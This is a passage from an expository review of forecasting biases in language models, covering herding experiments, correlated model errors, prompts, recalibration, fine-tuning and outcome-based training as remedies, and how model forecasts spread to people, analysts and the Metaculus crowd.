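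Many entrants may have copied too little. Dominus calculated that three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than the price from ten days earlier would have. Any of these entrants who saw that price and moved away from it gave their own judgement too much weight, which is the opposite of herding.

### Cascades in a trading experiment

An information cascade can start with very few people. Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price stays at 50. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders follow their signals and buy. The third trader's signal is to sell, but it cancels out only one of the earlier two, so there is still a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. The third trader should buy, and so should everyone after that, whatever their own signals are. Later traders learn nothing new from these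 trades, so if the first two signals were both wrong (a 9% chance), the mistake never gets corrected.

A price that responds to trades can prevent this. After two purchases, the price should be about 84. A third trader with a sell signal values the asset at 70 and should sell, while one with a buy signal values it at about 93 and should buy.

In a study published in 2009, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had 32 finance professionals in London trade in markets of this kind. In one version, the price adjusted fully to each trade, so everyone should have followed their own signal. In another, the price moved slowly because the dealer who set it thought there was probably no news about the asset. The traders knew there was news, so earlier trades contained information that wasn't yet in the price, and following the crowd was sometimes the best choice.

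In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In each round, the models stated what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. The table compares the models' average with the professionals' results.

| Decision | People, full price adjustment | Models, full price adjustment | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
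|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade after either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| … with the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| … against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| No trade after either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

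(Hansen and Lee estimated by simulation how often people traded with or against the crowd. In the remaining cases there was no majority to follow.)

The models never followed the crowd, and Hansen and Lee suggest that AI trading could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. But the models didn't avoid herding through good judgement, because with the slow price, following the crowd would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of their decisions. The professionals followed the crowd in about one in ten of the decisions where it was most profitable for them.

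The models' explanations show that they went wrong by ignoring the information in earlier trades. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the accuracy of its signal, valuing the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in either case. The same mistake explains why some models traded against the crowd when the price adjusted fully. A trader who always values the asset at 70 or 30 will sell after either signal once the price is above 70.

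After Hansen and Lee told the models when it was optimal to follow the crowd, the models followed it in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. Renaming the signals also had a large effect. The models followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but only 51% of the time when the colours were swapped. With the swapped colours, they traded against both signals in 25% of decisions.

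These models ignored other people's trades, while the models in *Fin-Bias* often followed a false rating. One possible reason is that a rating states a conclusion, while a model has to infer one from a list of trades. The studies also used mostly different models, so this explanation is a guess.

Cascades form among models when developers build them in. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) had models judge product quality and identify hate speech one after another, and showed that the models eventually all make the same decision. But in their design, the language model only reads the text. A separate program combines its reading with the earlier decisions using Bayes' rule, so we learn little from the cascade about how language models themselves respond to others' decisions.

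### Errors that models share without imitation

Models that never see one another's forecasts may make the same errors, since they learned from much of the same text. Spiro tested this on the 568 Metaculus questions described earlier. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, or 0.77 on average. The correlation was about the same without the questions whose answers the models had probably memorised. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

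Much of this correlation is mechanical, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. In the earlier example of two people who guess at random between 40% and 60%, the errors had a correlation of about 0.99.

Skilled forecasters also have correlated errors, even when they share no bias. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence each give 80% to half of the events and 20% to the rest, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each has a Brier score of 0.16, about the same as Claude's 0.161 in Spiro's test. If their forecasts are independent given the outcome, their errors have a correlation of 0.64. Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is higher, so the models may share something more, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between 0.77 and the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives for people. That range comes from an earlier paper, not from forecasts on these questions.

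Spiro's figures show that the three models' forecasts differed widely. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The published scores and correlations imply that these differences had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points. The same figures imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.15, better than that of Claude, the best of the three, but worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.084.

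A correlation also can't detect a bias that is the same on every question. If two models both raised all their forecasts by 10 points, the correlation between their errors wouldn't change. All three of Spiro's models gave the named events too high a probability on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias than the 0.77 correlation.

#### A fairer measure

Researchers can avoid the mechanical correlation by calculating correlations separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The outcome is constant within each group, so only the forecasts vary. The correlation then falls to zero for both the random guesses and the two skilled forecasters. A positive correlation still wouldn't prove that the forecasters made a shared mistake, because the same events will surprise two rational people who read the same news.

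To look for shared biases, a researcher could sort the questions by topic, split each topic's questions randomly into two halves, and calculate one model's average error on the first half and the other model's on the second. If the two averages rise and fall together across topics, the models probably share biases about those topics. Because the halves contain different questions, one surprising event can't affect both averages unless it settles questions in both halves.

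Ignoring the sign of the errors is a simpler but less reliable remedy. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared the absolute errors of ten models with those of prediction-market prices and found correlations between 0.19 and 0.41, so the models and the traders often did badly on different questions. Even these correlations can be partly mechanical, because two forecasters who give every event about a 10% chance will both have a large error whenever an event happens.

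Different errors are useful only if the forecasts are also reasonably accurate. In *TimeSeek*, Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation but forecast poorly even on the questions where most models beat the market. Metaculus's team of all 274 summer bots likewise scored well below its team of ten.

Models' forecasts may resemble one another more than they resemble people's. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested three sizes of Llama 2 and human experts on a neuroscience forecasting task. The models agreed more with one another than with the experts, as expected of three models from one family. Adding a human to a team of models always improved the team's accuracy when the method took each member's confidence into account. This advantage may shrink. Vaticinus Research cites a 2026 finding by Jeddi and colleagues that models' forecasts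 become more correlated with the human consensus as the models improve.

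## Where the biases come from and what reduces them

Language models make several of the errors that human forecasters make. The usual explanation is that they inherited these errors from human writing:

1. Human text contains biased forecasts.
2. Models learn the patterns in the text they train on.
3. Post-training does not remove these patterns.
4. Models therefore forecast with human biases.

Gao, Jiang and Yan argue in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* that a model's tendency to extrapolate comes from its training text. That text includes financial journalism, analysts' reports, transcripts of earnings calls and posts on investment forums, where writers often assume that recent performance will continue. Gao, Jiang and Yan also argue that post-training changes a model's tone and how well it follows instructions, but not what it has learned about how a series of numbers behaves. Post-training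 could even strengthen the bias, because the people who rate the model's answers may extrapolate too.

### Testing the premises

Human text contains both biased forecasts and their outcomes. If a model's training data include analysts' notes and the earnings that companies later reported, the model could learn how much analysts usually overestimate earnings. The data also include textbooks that describe the biases and explain how to avoid them.

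Models learn the patterns in text, but those patterns vary between documents. After "our forecast for next year is" in a broker's note, the best prediction of the next words is the analyst's number, which is probably too high. After "the company today reported earnings of", the best prediction is the true result. A base model learns to continue both documents, so we can't infer from this training alone which pattern an assistant will follow when asked for a forecast.

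*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced 32 cognitive biases to different stages of training. The researchers fine-tuned the same base models on the same instructions several times, changing only the random seed, to see how much the biases varied by chance. They also checked whether models with similar biases shared a base model or only the instruction data. The biases came mainly from pretraining, and fine-tuning modified them.

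This is evidence that biases arise before post-training, but not that biased human writing causes them. Copies of one base model also share an architecture and a method of splitting numbers into tokens. A model might give too much weight to the last value in a series because repeating something recent is often a good way to predict text. A direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one of them without the analysts' notes and forum posts.

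The weakest premise is that post-training leaves the biases unchanged. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three human biases were stronger in models with instruction training, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct. One was the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The others were a preference for certain outcomes over probable ones and a tendency to accept a bad argument if its conclusion is believable. None of these is a forecasting error, but OptimismBench's comparisons of base models with assistants show that post-training can also strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to answer yes.

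Post-training can also affect how sure a model says it is. Many developers train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 60% confidence earns the same reward as the same answer given with 99% confidence, so the reward does not discourage overconfidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such training can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves. One remedy is to add a reward based on the Brier score. If this added reward is 1 minus the squared error, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence earns 0.02 and one given with 60% confidence earns 0.64.

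*AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes the opposite problem. It says models hedge towards 50%, probably because of training on human ratings, but it doesn't compare models before and after that training. Its two examples of hedging, both from OpenAI's o3, are weak. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise within a month, when the index had historically done so about 61% of the time. In the other, o3 lowered the chance that a swimming record would survive the next month from 98% to 97%. That month included the Paris Olympics, so some extra caution was reasonable.

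### Larger and newer models

If language models' biases came only from imitating human writing, larger models should be more biased, because they are better at predicting text. Bini and colleagues gave 16 questions from psychology experiments to twelve models of different sizes and generations, released between 2022 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked each model every question 100 times and classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or neither.

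Ten questions were about beliefs, such as whether a model ignores base rates, anchors on a number or overestimates its own score. The other six were about preferences. One of these has two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choices as most people all 100 times.

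The table shows how the share of each kind of answer changed, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older | +41 | −33 | −23 | +27 |
| Larger models minus smaller | +24 | −16 | −33 | +22 (not significant) |

Newer and larger models had more rational beliefs but more human-like preferences. Google's models show the change in beliefs most clearly. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Among the other large models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each gave mostly rational answers to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five.

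Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models have more rational beliefs because more data and computing power help them find the statistically correct answer, and that preferences become more human-like because developers train newer models more heavily on human feedback. They did not test either idea. Another possibility is that textbooks explain the correct answers to belief questions, but nobody can look up the correct attitude to risk, so a model asked what it prefers has mostly human preferences to draw on. The inheritance argument would then apply better to preferences than to beliefs, which include forecasts.

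Repeating the belief questions added little evidence, because GPT-4 gave the same kind of answer all 100 times on nine of the ten. Many of the questions are also famous, so a larger model may simply have memorized more of the published answers. The artificial series described earlier avoid this problem. On those series, the larger Claude and Gemini models made more rational forecasts one period ahead but still extrapolated too much five periods ahead. Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models made worse forecasts of explosive growth.

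The result on preferences also looks weaker in a more realistic task. Bini and colleagues showed six models 1,000 share price charts and asked how much to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show gains. The smaller GPT and Gemini models invested slightly less in such shares, with coefficients of −0.011 and −0.030 on the measure of eye-catching gains. The coefficients for the larger GPT and Gemini models were closer to zero, at about −0.002 and −0.008, so these models mostly lacked the human habit. Only the larger Claude model, at about +0.017, clearly invested more in such shares, as people do.

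### Prompts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be rational. Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking the models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase could be due to chance. Switching from an older model to a newer one had about twelve times as large an effect on answers to the belief questions.

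Asking the models to act as ordinary retail investors made their preferences slightly less rational but had no clear effect on their beliefs. If the models had learned retail investors' mistaken beliefs and could reproduce them on request, this prompt should have brought those beliefs out.

Longer instructions did no better. On three of the preference questions, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which didn't help. They also tried a summary of the best-known human errors in choices about risk, with an instruction to avoid them, but rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The summary may also have made human-like answers more likely by describing them.

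Gao and colleagues tested prompts on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which forecast the artificial series from Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment, where *ρ* is the persistence of the series. Gao and colleagues regressed the model's forecast errors on its forecast revisions, so a negative slope again indicates overreaction. One prompt began "You are a sophisticated rational investor." Another defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it.

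| Persistence (*ρ*) | No instruction | "Rational investor" | Warning about extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 |

The rational-investor sentence changed almost nothing. The warning helped least at *ρ* = 0, where past values don't help predict future ones and a correction mattered most. It reduced the slope there by only 4%, compared with 42% at *ρ* = 1, where repeating the last value is the best possible forecast.

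The results were similar for the monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500. With no instruction, each additional point of return last month raised Qwen's forecast for the next month by 0.394 points. The rational-investor sentence increased this effect to 0.430, and the warning reduced it to 0.234. Real returns tend to reverse slightly, so even with the warning, the forecasts moved in the wrong direction.

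Prompt writers can also add one bias on purpose to cancel another. Metaculus advises its bots to favour the status quo. When "yes" means that something changes, as it usually does in Metaculus's tournaments, this advice counteracts a tendency to answer yes. On a question such as "Will the prime minister still be in office in June?", where "yes" means no change, it makes the tendency worse. Nearly all of Metaculus's in-house bots share the prompt, so comparing them can't show how much the advice helps.

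Prompts that look better in testing can also do worse in use. Metaculus searched automatically for a prompt that would bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to those of its human community. On about 350 live questions in autumn 2025, the model averaged 2.76 points with the new prompt and 4.71 with the old one.

### Recalibration

The usual method of recalibrating a model's forecasts, called Platt scaling, works with the logit of a probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds:

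logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The corrected probability *p′* comes from

logit(*p′*) = *a* × logit(*p*) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are numbers that a researcher estimates from past forecasts and outcomes.

The number *a* corrects hedging or overconfidence. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 80% has its odds raised from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, because 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. The new probability is 8/9, or about 89%. A forecast of 20% becomes 11%, while 50% stays at 50%. A value of *a* below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence.

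A negative *b* corrects a yes-lean because it lowers every forecast. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.69 halves the odds of Yes, so 80% becomes 67%, 50% becomes 33% and 20% becomes 11%.

Metaculus used this method for the correction mentioned earlier, which improved bots' Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The gain is large for a correction that needs no new research. It is close to the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025, although the two figures come from different sets of questions.

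The last step of *AIA Forecaster*'s system applies the same formula, with *b* = 0 and *a* = √3, or about 1.73. This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, it improved the Brier score of averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The researchers took √3 from earlier theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts rather than choosing it to suit these questions. When they estimated the correction from a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104. A correction that suits one set of questions may therefore work less well on another.

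The gain doesn't prove that each forecast was hedged, because the system averages several forecasts. An average can be too close to 50% even when each forecast is rational, as in the earlier example of two people with separate evidence. The same correction also improved the superforecasters' forecasts. The best value of *a* was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system. Both sets of forecasts were too cautious on these questions, and averaging may partly explain why.

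Recalibration has limits that better data can't remove. It never changes the order of the forecasts, so if a model gives a merger a higher probability than a strike, the merger will still have the higher probability after the correction. It also moves forecasts on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth. And because it treats all questions alike, it can't fix forecasts that are too optimistic about companies and too pessimistic about elections.

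Correcting a bias also works only if the bias stays the same from one set of questions to the next. Suppose a bot knows nothing and answers 50% to everything in a season when 20% of questions resolve Yes, so the right correction turns each 50% into 20%. If 33% of the next season's questions resolve Yes, the corrected forecasts will be 13 points too low. Human forecasts have the same problem. In *Crowds Believe in You*, correcting people's optimism about their own goals gave only a small gain on newer markets, which could have been due to chance.

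### Averaging

How much averaging helps depends on how large the noise in a model's forecasts is compared with their shared bias. Suppose each run of a model has the same bias *B* on a question, plus independent noise with variance *V*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* runs, leaving out the part that nobody could predict, is

*B*² + *V*/*n*.

If the bias is 10 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, one run has an expected squared error of 0.02. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 0.011, and averaging more runs can't reduce it below 0.01.

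The results in *AIA Forecaster* fit this pattern. Single forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1182, and averages of ten scored 0.1140. Since averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the independent noise, averaging an unlimited number would lower the score only to about 0.1135. On a larger set of questions, most of the gain also came from the first five runs.

Having another model read the forecasts and choose the best one scored 0.1191, which was worse than a plain average. Models judging other forecasts gave too much weight to outliers. A model did better when it looked for disagreements among the ten forecasts, searched the news to settle them, and changed the average only when it was highly confident. The searches added information that averaging can't supply, which improved the score to 0.1125.

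Combining different bots can cancel biases that differ between them, if the bots are good enough. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with its professional forecasters. The best bot alone scored −4.51, where zero means accuracy equal to the professionals'. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse.

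### Fine-tuning on rational forecasts

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tens of thousands of examples in which the prompt contained a series of numbers and the answer was the rational forecast.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. LoRA might add the product of two tables, one of 5,000 by 16 and the other of 16 by 5,000. Training then adjusts only 160,000 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's original total. Computing for the whole project cost a few hundred dollars.

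The training data contained 128 artificial series for each of six levels of persistence (*ρ*), and the test used new series. After training, the slope of errors on revisions went from −0.456 to −0.073 at *ρ* = 0 and from −0.260 to −0.027 at *ρ* = 1. None of the six slopes after training was statistically distinguishable from zero.

When *ρ* = 0, the best forecast is always zero, and training brought Qwen's forecasts much closer to it. Before training, its forecasts one period ahead had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series itself (20), as if it were nearly repeating the last value. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the change from the last value, since answering "no change" repeats that value. After training, the standard deviation was 4.0, and the mean squared error had fallen from about 89% above the minimum to about 4% above it.

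Forecasts two periods ahead improved less. At *ρ* = 0, they averaged 6.0 after training instead of zero, and their mean squared error was still about 46% above the minimum. These errors also make the slope look better than it should. The revision is the new one-period forecast minus the old two-period forecast, so erratic two-period forecasts make the revisions larger and push the slope towards zero. If the two-period forecasts had been exactly right, the same one-period forecasts would have given a slope of −1. The fall in the one-period errors is therefore better evidence than the slope that the training worked.

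The test series also had the same six levels of persistence as the training series. The experiment shows that the model learned to handle new examples of a familiar problem, but not whether it would extrapolate less when reading a company's accounts.

#### Real returns

Nobody knows the rational forecast for real shares, so Gao and colleagues trained a version of the model on actual returns. Each example gave a company's returns for the past 12 months, without its name or the dates, and the correct answer was the next month's return. The training data covered 2001 to 2011, and the test data covered 2016 to 2024.

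The weight on last month's return went from 0.394 to −0.120. The model had stopped projecting recent returns forward and now expected them to reverse. They did reverse, but by less. In the test period, the weight that best described actual returns was −0.048:

| | Effect of a return 10 points higher last month |
|---|---|
| Forecast before training | +3.9 points |
| Forecast after training | −1.2 points |
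| Actual return | −0.5 points |

The trained model therefore overshot by a factor of two and a half. The figure for actual returns is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to zero, which excludes the trained model's −0.120. The model may have overshot because reversals were stronger in the training period, which included the 2008 financial crisis. Its weight was still much closer to the actual figure than the original model's was.

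The forecasts still exaggerated the differences between companies. If forecasts are rational, a company with a forecast one point higher should return one point more on average. With the model's forecasts after training, it returned only 0.14 points more. With the forecasts from before training, it returned 0.07 points less, so the model had begun to rank companies in the right direction.

Training also made the model too optimistic. The original model's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as actual returns, while the trained model's averaged 2.9%, which would compound to about 41% a year. Gao and colleagues' main regression can't detect this optimism because it compares companies within the same month, which removes the average level. Checking for other biases is therefore important after fine-tuning a model to remove one.

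Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning corrected the bias and prompts did not, and they take this as evidence that the bias lies in the model's learned weights. But fine-tuning can remove an error whatever its cause, so the result doesn't show whether such models learned extrapolation from investors. It does show that extrapolation is avoidable in them.

### Training on resolved questions

A developer can also train a model on real forecasting questions and reward it according to the outcomes. The Brier score is a suitable reward because it favours honest probabilities. Because the reward depends on outcomes rather than human opinions, the model can learn to depart from what people would say. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that this kind of training substantially improved calibration and accuracy.

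*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes one such project by the forecasting firm Mantic. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen before a given date, each with a research summary. On questions from Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect forecasts score 100. The improvement means that the model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 69%, up from 65%.

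Some of the gain may not be forecasting skill. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so they included events during and after the test period. The test questions were new to the model, but learning how other events of 2025 turned out could have helped it answer them.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, avoided this problem by testing only on questions that resolved after all the training questions. They trained a small Qwen3.5 model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search for evidence during training, without seeing the market price. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. (On a test of 265 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.07 by chance.)

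The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 and further ahead of three other leading models. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of these models, and the market price scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by leaving out those on which the market was already nearly certain. Still, the training made the model less overconfident but did not make it a good forecaster.

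It's also doubtful that the model learned to do better research. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as discipline, but calibration improved about as much in a version that did no searching. The model may mainly have learned to give more moderate probabilities.

One of the published examples suggests how this could happen. The trained model was asked whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, and it had access to information up to 11 June. It found only old articles, reasoned about what Trump would do if he won the 2024 election, and answered 20%. The meeting didn't happen, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

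A reward based only on the outcome can't distinguish this from good reasoning. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that such rewards give little guidance about which steps were useful and may teach a model to rely on base rates. Relying on base rates would help a model that leans towards Yes, since most questions resolve No, but it could also make the model react too little to news. The choice of training questions also matters. In *Curating the Future*, training on questions generated automatically from news articles made models worse until the researchers selected the questions more carefully.

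Training on outcomes may also make a model's errors less like those of other models. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found had two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little, but both improved when combined with the trained model. Mantic chose the combination on the same questions it used to measure the benefit, so the advantage on new questions is probably smaller.

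## When people adopt the models' forecasts

Many people consult the same few models, so one model's errors can spread in four ways:

1. People take a model's advice when they make their own forecasts. Researchers have observed this in experiments.
2. Published forecasts, such as those of analysts or the Metaculus crowd, absorb the model's errors. There is suggestive evidence of this among analysts, but a test on Metaculus found no clear effect.
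3. Forecasts change the outcome itself, for example when investors who expect a higher price buy and push it up. This happens in simulated markets of language models, but any effect of the models' forecasts on real prices or inflation is conjecture.
4. Developers train new models on text that earlier models influenced. For forecasting biases, this is also conjecture.

### Better individuals, a worse crowd

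Suppose a hundred people forecast a company's sales. Their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 10, so the average of their forecasts has an error of only 10/√100 = 1. Now everyone gives 30% weight to the same forecast from one model, whose error has a standard deviation of 8 and is independent of theirs. The typical errors become:

- one person: √(0.7² × 10² + 0.3² × 8²) = 7.4
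- the average: √(0.7² × 1² + 0.3² × 8²) = 2.5

Each person's forecast becomes more accurate, but the average forecast becomes two and a half times worse, because every forecast now contains the model's error and averaging doesn't cancel it. Individual accuracy would be highest with even more weight on the model, about 61%, while the best weight for the average is about 1.5%.

Consulting different models helps if their errors differ. If the models were equally accurate and their errors independent, people would have to be divided among at least 12 models before their average forecast was more accurate than it would be if nobody used a model. Real models share some of their errors, so people would need more models than that.

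The crowd can also gain from a single model. In a group of eight or fewer, people's errors cancel less, so the model's advice improves the average. A large crowd can gain too if its members share an error. Suppose each person's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 6 and a private part with a standard deviation of 8, which still makes 10 in total. The average then has an error of about 6.1, and giving the model 30% weight reduces it to 4.9. But if the model's error is always proportional to the shared error and in the same direction, the average's error rises to 6.6. A model with human biases is therefore a poor way to correct a crowd that has the same biases.

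### Experiments with advice

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from November 2023 in which 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's value in rubles and the number of commercial flights on one day. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to ignore base rates, take extreme positions and admit no uncertainty. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

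The table gives average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors:

| | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

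Across all six questions, individuals' errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. When asked directly, the biased assistant overestimated all six quantities, by 13% to 471%, but even a poor estimate can help someone who has no idea how many flights there are in a day. The smaller errors therefore don't mean that people filtered out the biased assistant's faults.

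The Bitcoin question also distorted the comparison. Participants had to forecast the network's computing speed, a huge number that some may have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast from users of the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups' medians, and closer to the actual value.

Without that question, people with the biased assistant still did better individually than the control group, but their median forecast had almost twice the error of the control group's. This matches the example of the hundred people and suggests that people with the biased assistant did pass on some of the model's bias. Part of the individual gain may have come from avoiding wild guesses, which hardly affect a median. The good assistant improved both individual forecasts and the median.

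The evidence is limited because Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to leave out the Bitcoin question, and only five others remain. The assistant's own forecast for the number of flights was 46% too high, yet its users had the smallest errors of the three groups on that question, so they didn't simply copy it. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

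Another experiment found that ChatGPT made forecasts worse. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. According to Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), the participants made a first forecast, then either consulted ChatGPT on their own or talked to colleagues, and then revised it. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic, raising their forecasts by about $5 on average, and also more overconfident and less accurate. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

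The accuracy result is based on one company's shares, and the optimists would have done better if Nvidia's shares had performed more strongly. The change in optimism doesn't depend on what the shares did next, and it's consistent with the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, in which seeing a model's answer raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

How far a model's errors spread also depends on how much people trust it. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 people in the United States. In one, everyone read the same forecast of a 5% return on the S&P 500, but it was attributed to either Goldman Sachs analysts, analysts using AI or an AI model. People moved their own expectations towards the forecast less when AI was involved, because they found it less credible. Naming ChatGPT as the source didn't help. This distrust limits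 the spread of a model's errors only when people know the forecast came from a model, and an analyst who uses ChatGPT may not say so.

### Analysts' forecasts

Cao and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek about Chinese companies, and they looked for the same bias in analysts. They compared earnings forecasts from analysts at US and Chinese brokerages before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Afterward, the US-based analysts became more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to the China-based analysts, by 0.4% of the share price. For a share that costs 20 yuan, that is 0.08 yuan of earnings, about a fifth of the average gap between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's earnings forecasts.

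US-based analysts also became relatively more optimistic about companies whose bad news appeared mainly in Chinese media, and relatively less optimistic about companies whose good news appeared mainly there. ChatGPT's forecasts had the same pattern. Anything that made Chinese-language news harder for US-based analysts to get after 2022 might explain their shift, but a general change of mood about China would not.

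Cao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they don't know which analysts used ChatGPT. They found no significant shift for US companies, but their estimate was 0.26% of the share price, not far below the 0.4% for Chinese companies. Newer tools may spread less of this bias, because letting both models search the web reduced the gap between their forecasts by about three-quarters.

Studies of how AI affects analysts' accuracy disagree. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu studied the data firm FactSet's 2023 launch of an AI platform. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40% more sources in their reports, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. Xue and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the reports' more even mix of good and bad news, which is harder to turn into one number. By contrast, *AI-powered Analysts* found that brokerages with more AI issued more accurate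 earnings forecasts, partly because AI reduced analysts' optimism.

Neither result shows whether analysts pass on a model's own bias. An increase in the size of errors doesn't show their direction, and brokerages that invest heavily in AI may also have better data or staff.

### The Metaculus crowd

Spiro tested whether ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 affected the Metaculus crowd, using 179 questions that were open before and after it. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini later gave, with a correlation of 0.20.

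But the crowd and the models could both have been moving towards the truth. Spiro therefore estimated

change in the crowd's forecast = *a* + *b* × (outcome − old forecast) + *c* × (models' forecast − old forecast).

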